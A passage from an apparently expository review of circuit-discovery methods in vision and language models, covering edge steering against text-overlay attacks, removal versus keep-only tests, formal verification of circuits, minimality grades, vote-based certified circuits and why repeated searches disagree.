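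Żukowska and colleagues suggest that defending against bezel text has a greater downside because bezel text disturbs the picture more, but there may be another reason. An appendix table lists how often each attack word misled the unsteered network. For the twelve words with individual steering results, these rates average about 39% for large text, 61% for small text and 67% for bezel text. Yet in the steering experiment all three attacks start at about 39%, and the rates for single words closely match those for large text. The researchers may therefore have tested all three defences on pictures with large text. If so, the bezel results measure how well a direction learned from text along the border works against text in the middle, and this mismatch could explain the greater downside.

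Weakening signals at random might also make the attacks less successful, so the researchers steered random sets of edges of the same size as the circuit. This reduced the attacks' success much less, and less consistently, although it harmed accuracy about as much at high strengths. Steering sets drawn only from outside the circuit didn't reduce the attacks' success until the network's general performance had collapsed, and strong steering in the early and middle layers sometimes made the attacks more successful. This control is the best evidence that the search found edges with a special role in reading the text. The masking experiments on the causal explanatory graphs had no comparable control.

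Random edges did help noticeably in a second experiment. In the RoCOCO benchmark, a network must find the right caption for a picture when some of the other captions mention dangerous objects. OpenCLIP wrongly retrieved such a caption for 11.7% of the pictures. Steering with the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this to between 4.9% and 5.7% and barely changed how often the network found the right caption. Steering random edges lowered the rate of these errors to about 9%, roughly two-fifths of the same improvement. The gun circuits clearly matter more than random edges, but the control shows that they don't account for the whole effect.

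### Earlier work on connections

Żukowska and colleagues describe Vi-CD as the first edge-based circuit discovery in vision transformers, which seems right. Their claim that earlier work on vision considered only circuits of neurons is too broad. Ahmad and colleagues, whom the Vi-CD paper doesn't cite, had been cutting the connections between channels in convolutional classifiers since 2023. Rajaram and colleagues had also cut the edges between groups of neurons in InceptionV1.

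Besides applying to a different type of network than weight cutting, Vi-CD replaces a signal with its value from a matching image instead of setting it to zero, can change signals on skip connections, and keeps unimportant edges swapped while it tests the rest. Weight cutting is finer-grained because it works with single channels, whereas an edge in Vi-CD carries the whole output of a head or MLP.

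The framework by Kim and colleagues came before Vi-CD and also concerns vision transformers, but it intervenes on nodes rather than connections. It trains autoencoders to describe the residual stream after each block as a combination of learned features, and uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the class logit through features already selected in the next layer. To test the resulting circuits, the researchers replaced features with their median values. Scoring connections still improved the choice of nodes. In a ViT-B, selecting features by their links to those already chosen gave a faithfulness of 74.2%, compared with 64.9% for ranking each feature by its total effect. Correcting the gradients raised faithfulness to 94.1%.

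## Checking that the isolated part is sufficient, minimal and repeatable

The claim that a few channels or edges are the basis of a prediction implies that the network needs them and could do without the rest. An experimenter can test whether they are necessary by removing them and checking whether the prediction fails. To test whether they are sufficient, the experimenter keeps only those channels or edges, replaces everything else, and checks whether the network still makes the same prediction.

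### Removing a part and keeping only that part

A part can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The two outputs below depend on inputs a and b, which both equal 1 on the image under study. Removing an input sets it to 0.

| Output | Nothing removed | Only a removed | Only b removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

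The earlier example with neurons A and B, 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), simplifies to min(1, a + b). It works like a logical OR, so a is sufficient but not necessary. The output ReLU(a + b − 1) works like a logical AND. Here a is necessary but not sufficient, since the output is 0 whether we remove a or keep only a.

Cutting one input at a time misses the OR pair, as before. It also counts the AND pair twice, because the two separate effects of −1 add up to −2, although the output can fall by only 1.

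As in the earlier example of the wolf's head and tail, restoring inputs one at a time finds the OR pair but misses the AND pair. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends removing inputs to find AND pairs and restoring them to find OR pairs. In transformers, an AND can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when one head backs up another.

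Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that the two tests also call for different minimal circuits. Take

y = min(1, a + b) + ReLU(c + d − 1)

with all four inputs equal to 1, so that y = 2. The smallest part that preserves y on its own consists of c, d and either a or b. The smallest part whose removal brings y down to 0 consists of a, b and either c or d. If a search returns a, c and d, an experimenter who removes them will find that y falls only to 1, because b still supplies the OR. The result doesn't mean that a, c and d were the wrong choice, only that b was a spare.

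Chen and colleagues propose searching in both directions and comparing the results. An edge that matters only when removed belongs to an AND, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR, and one that matters both ways makes a separate contribution. The two searches need matching thresholds, or edges with separate contributions will look like ANDs or ORs. The team developed the method for language models. Effects in any real network are also graded, so many edges won't fit neatly into these three types.

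For image classifiers, Ahmad and colleagues ran a removal test by masking critical neurons, while the accuracy of Vi-CD's class circuits came from a keep-only test, so the two results are not interchangeable.

### Controls

A circuit's score on either test needs a comparison, and the most obvious one is with random parts of the same size. Makou and colleagues compared each of the 75 circuits from their copying experiment with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100. This was a fairly easy test, because they didn't require the random edges to connect. In their largest model, the circuits contained only about 3% of the edges, and a random 3% will rarely include an unbroken route from input to output. A stricter control would draw the same number of edges from each layer and require at least one complete route.

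The test also needs new images of the class, and images of other classes for the reason given with Vi-CD's class circuits. The experimenter should report how often a circuit recognises wolves and how often it mislabels other animals as wolves.

It also helps to repeat the test with a second replacement signal. Makou and colleagues found that edges selected for only one group of words, such as rare ones, helped slightly more on that group than on others. The advantage was between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points of accuracy when the replacement values came from another input, but it nearly vanished with zeros and was no longer significant with averages. However, zeros reduced the three largest models almost to chance, and a second replacement is informative only if the network can still do the task with it.

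A test of selected edges must keep only those edges. Many circuit studies keep every edge that leaves a selected node, which lets information through on edges the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiment, keeping these extra edges raised the measured accuracy of the same selected set by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

### Guarantees for all nearby images

A test on new images still covers only a limited number of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that a circuit matches its network on every image within a small region. It uses neural network verification, a set of methods developed mainly to prove that small changes to an image can't alter a classifier's answer.

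Their requirement for input robustness is

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of x

Here f_G is the full network's logit for the correct class, f_C is the circuit's logit with all other nodes set to a fixed value such as zero, and δ is the largest difference allowed. An image is within ε of x if no pixel value differs by more than ε.

Hadad and colleagues call robustness to replacement "patching robustness". A circuit has this property at an image x if, for every image z within ε of x, its logit on x stays within δ of f_G(x) when the nodes outside the circuit take the values they would have on z.

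A verifier normally examines one network at a time, so the researchers combine the network and the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, the full network and a copy restricted to the circuit receive the same image, and the verifier checks whether their logits can differ by more than δ. For replacement, the full network processes z and the copy processes x, with the copy's nodes outside the circuit taking their activations from the full network. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, bounds the values each unit can take across the region. If these bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases. It then proves the requirement, finds an image that breaks it, or reaches its time limit, usually 45 seconds.

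The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works back from the last layer, removing a node whenever the requirement still holds without it. The ordinary version checks the requirement on three images of one class. The certified version removes a node only if the verifier proves that the requirement still holds for the whole region around those images.

The table gives average results for input robustness, with zero as the replacement value. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs, and TaxiNet contains runway images that a network uses to estimate a number for steering an aircraft.

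| Dataset | Nodes in the network | Circuit size: ordinary / certified | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Search time in seconds: ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 / 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 / 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 / 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 / 180 |

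(The paper gives 31 neurons for the MNIST network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits were necessarily robust, because the search rejected every removal that the verifier couldn't prove safe. They needed only one to three extra nodes on average, which is the more interesting result. The ordinary search was a weak baseline, though, because it used no altered images. Searching with slightly altered copies of the three images might have closed much of the gap in far less time, although it would not have given a proof.

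The results also depend heavily on the requirement. On MNIST, ε was 0.01 and δ was 2. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε to 0.05, none of the ordinary circuits were robust, but the certified ones kept about 29 of the 34 neurons, so they no longer isolated much. Another test required only that the correct class keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Under this rule, 73% of the ordinary circuits were robust, with an average of 5.2 neurons. Many circuits that fail the logit requirement may therefore still give the right answer reliably.

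Of the circuits found using zeros as replacement values, 46.4% passed the test of robustness to replacement on CIFAR-10, compared with 33.3% of those found using averages. All the certified circuits passed, but each took about 90 minutes to find. These percentages exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. Every method found circuits containing about 65 of the 72 filters, probably because δ was only 0.1.

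On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 when signals were replaced with zeros and 19.2 when they were replaced with averages. Smaller circuits can pass the certified search because it replaces signals with their values on slightly altered copies of the same image, which still contain nearly all the evidence for the class. If ε were zero, every replaced node would keep its original value, and a circuit with no nodes at all would pass. A later experiment did produce one empty circuit, which the researchers left out of their results. Robustness to replacement therefore shows that a circuit can withstand small disturbances elsewhere in the network, but not that it can produce the prediction without the other nodes' information. Showing that would require the set of altered images to include some without the object, which would be much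 harder to certify.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art networks, and transformers are especially difficult. Their largest network has 72 filters, compared with 2,048 channels in the last stage of ResNet-50 alone.

### Four grades of minimality

A circuit can reproduce the network's output and still contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using an example built from the XOR operation, ⊕. The XOR of several zeros and ones is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The example has inputs x₁ and x₂ and six parts:

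v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six parts. Equal parts cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its parts also equals x₂ for every input.

| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All six parts |
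| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The full set is quasi-minimal because it fails without v₁, but v₆ contributes nothing. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing any one part gives a wrong output, yet removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is correct. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ has no spare parts, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, but v₁ does the same job alone. (The paper uses v₁ to v₅ as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By its own definition that circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five parts breaks it.)

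The same thing can happen in an ordinary network:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1

Removing any one of the three terms changes y, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three. But the two ReLU terms cancel, so removing both leaves y unchanged. In a classifier, the same search would keep two channels with exactly opposite effects, even though both could be removed together.

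Stronger guarantees of minimality require more checks. For a network with n parts, going through them repeatedly until no single part can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take around n² checks. A search that repeatedly halves the candidates needs about log n checks, but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

A single pass through the parts is enough for subset-minimality if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. XOR violates this condition, because v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for circuits that are robust to both inputs and replacements, provided two requirements are met. First, the replacement region must include the input region. Second, if one set of nodes takes its values from one image in the region and the other nodes take theirs from another, some single image in the region must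 produce that combination. Grant and colleagues' result on unreal combinations suggests that trained networks will rarely meet the second requirement exactly.

Finding the smallest circuit involves blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks the network's answer. If adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set of parts that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. For min(1, a + b), the only blocking set is a and b together, so a circuit needs only one of them. For ReLU(a + b − 1), a and b are each a blocking set, so a circuit needs both.

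The researchers tried this on 50 MNIST images, looking for blocking sets of up to three neurons. The search took thousands of verifier calls per image and gave a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched this bound, so they were as small as possible, provided the condition on adding parts held. The approach would be infeasible for Vi-CD's graph, because its 2,041 edges form about 1.4 billion groups of three.

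### Voting across image sets

These certificates apply to a circuit that someone has already found, and they don't show whether the search would find it again with other photographs. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a method that can be added to any search:

1. Take the images of one class, usually 50, and delete each with a probability of 0.6. About 20 remain.
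2. Run the search on the remaining images and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
4. Include a component if the evidence shows that the search selects it in more than 95% of such runs, and exclude it if the search leaves it out in more than 95%.
5. Abstain on all other components, which also keeps them out of the circuit.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the search selects a channel in 96% of runs, and someone then replaces one of the 50 photographs. Since 60% of runs delete that photograph, the replacement can affect at most 40%. Even if the search dropped the channel in all of those runs, it would still select the channel in at least 56% of runs, a majority. If someone replaced two photographs, only the 36% of runs that delete both would be certain to give the same result, so the channel could lose its majority.

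In general, the majority is safe against r added, deleted or replaced images, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here τ is the voting threshold and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r = 1. The main guarantee for image classifiers therefore covers a change to only one image. It holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the 1,000 runs only estimate the true vote.

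Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged after such an edit, but they prove only that each included channel keeps its majority. A channel that fell from 96% to 56% would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold, so rerunning the method would leave it out of the circuit.

### What the voted circuits achieved

The researchers tested the method on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 100 ImageNet classes. For the ResNets, the basic search scored the channels at the end of each of the four stages and kept a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. The keep-only test then set all the other channels at those points to zero.

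The table gives the average accuracy for ResNet-101 and, in brackets, the share of channels kept. Besides ImageNet, it covers four datasets of unusual images: photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), familiar objects in new settings and poses (OOD-CV), blurred images (ImageNet-C), and objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ImageNet-O).

| Dataset | Full network | Basic search | With voting |
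|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

Anani and colleagues conclude that voting removes misleading channels and leaves a circuit that captures the class better, but their ImageNet-A results may have another explanation. The test used only images of the circuit's own class, so removing channels that support other classes can raise the score, as in Vi-CD's accuracy test. A circuit with 94% accuracy where the network has 7% also doesn't reproduce the network's behaviour.

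The ImageNet-O result strengthens this suspicion. If these images show none of the 1,000 classes, 98% accuracy can't mean that the circuits recognised the objects correctly. Running each circuit on images of other classes would show whether the suspicion is correct, but the paper doesn't report this control.

The ImageNet figures come from the same images used in the search, and the researchers report the best circuit size for each dataset after seeing the results. But the four unusual datasets provide new images.

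They inspected some of the channels that the vote left out. For the class "digital watch", many of these responded to hands and wrists, while the included channels responded to watch faces and dials. Leaving out the hand and wrist channels may give a better watch detector. But if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful circuit should contain those channels, and they would be especially useful to someone checking whether the network relies on unreliable cues.

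A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs improved on the basic search, but the 95% threshold did much better, so voting did more than average out noise. The benefit was small in ViT-B/16, where voting changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. In the language model GPT-2 Small, voted circuits were at least as accurate as the basic ones with up to 80% fewer edges.

Guarantees against larger changes need more images. Deleting each image with a probability of 0.99 protects against 59 changes, but keeps an average of only half an image from a set of 50. With 1,000 images per class, circuits with this guarantee still beat those from the basic search on all five datasets.

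The 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 for a single search, because the software scored each image once and reused the scores. A sequential search like Vi-CD can't reuse scores this way because each of its tests depends on the edges it has already dropped, so a thousand votes would require a thousand searches.

When the researchers repeated the whole voting procedure with 40 different random seeds, the circuits for a class had an average overlap (Jaccard similarity) of 0.973. Vi-CD's lower overlap isn't directly comparable because its repeated searches used new samples of images, while these runs all started from the same 50 images.

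Even perfect overlap between runs doesn't show that the selected channels matter. A search that returned the same 100 channels regardless of the images would get all of them through the vote. Voting can also discard channels that do matter. Suppose a sequential search on min(1, a + b) keeps a in half the runs and b in the other half. Neither input gets near 95%, so the voted circuit contains neither and outputs 0.

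### When repeated searches disagree

Makou and colleagues observed this problem in their copying experiment, which used four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixture of all four. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. There, the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of it. Requiring edges to appear in every condition had removed some that could substitute for one another.

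When repeated searches return different circuits, the method may be at fault, or the network may be able to do the task in several ways. Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations:

- The search is unstable, so small differences between samples change its choices.
- Several different sets of edges pass the test equally well, so there is no single minimal circuit to find.
- The network has several independent routes, each able to do the task.

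The search results were unstable. In the largest model, three searches with fresh samples from the same group of words found circuits that shared only 21% to 27% of their edges. The circuits still worked almost equally well on one another's test data. Across all five models, a circuit's accuracy on another sample was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own.

There was also good evidence that different sets of edges can pass the same test. Edges found for only one group of words had no accuracy on their own. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on every group. The gain on the other groups was 81% to 97% of the gain on the group they were found for. If these edges had performed a special computation for rare words, they should have helped much less with common ones.

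To check that this test could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first symbol, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. In the six models they used, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and removing MLPs did the reverse, which confirmed that the rules used different routes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule.

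The evidence for independent routes is weaker. Removing a circuit from the language models reduced accuracy on the copying task to zero in 69 of 75 cases, and to at most 0.44% in the other six. If a complete spare route had existed outside the circuit, the model should have kept some of its accuracy, just as min(1, a + b) stays above zero when only a is removed. The replacement signals might have disrupted an intact spare route, but a simpler explanation is that the alternative circuits share essential edges and differ only in their other edges.

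A spare can also be inactive until something else fails. In the earlier pruning example, S was inactive until removing P activated it. Makou and colleagues cite reports of attention heads in language models that contribute more after other heads are removed. In such cases, the intervention creates part of the circuit that the experimenter then finds.

All this evidence comes from language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and from the small transformers trained on two rules. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but nobody appears to have repeated the tests on image classifiers. Żukowska and colleagues' explanation that Vi-CD's circuits differ because the network is redundant therefore remains untested.

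Makou and colleagues note that targeted removal of several circuits could provide the missing evidence. An experimenter who had found two different circuits for "wolf" could remove each one separately and then both. If the network still recognises wolves after either removal but not after both, it has two routes that can replace each other. If removing either circuit destroys the prediction, the network depends on edges the circuits share or requires both circuits at once. Keeping only one circuit at a time would distinguish these two cases, because a circuit that depends on the other can't preserve the prediction alone.
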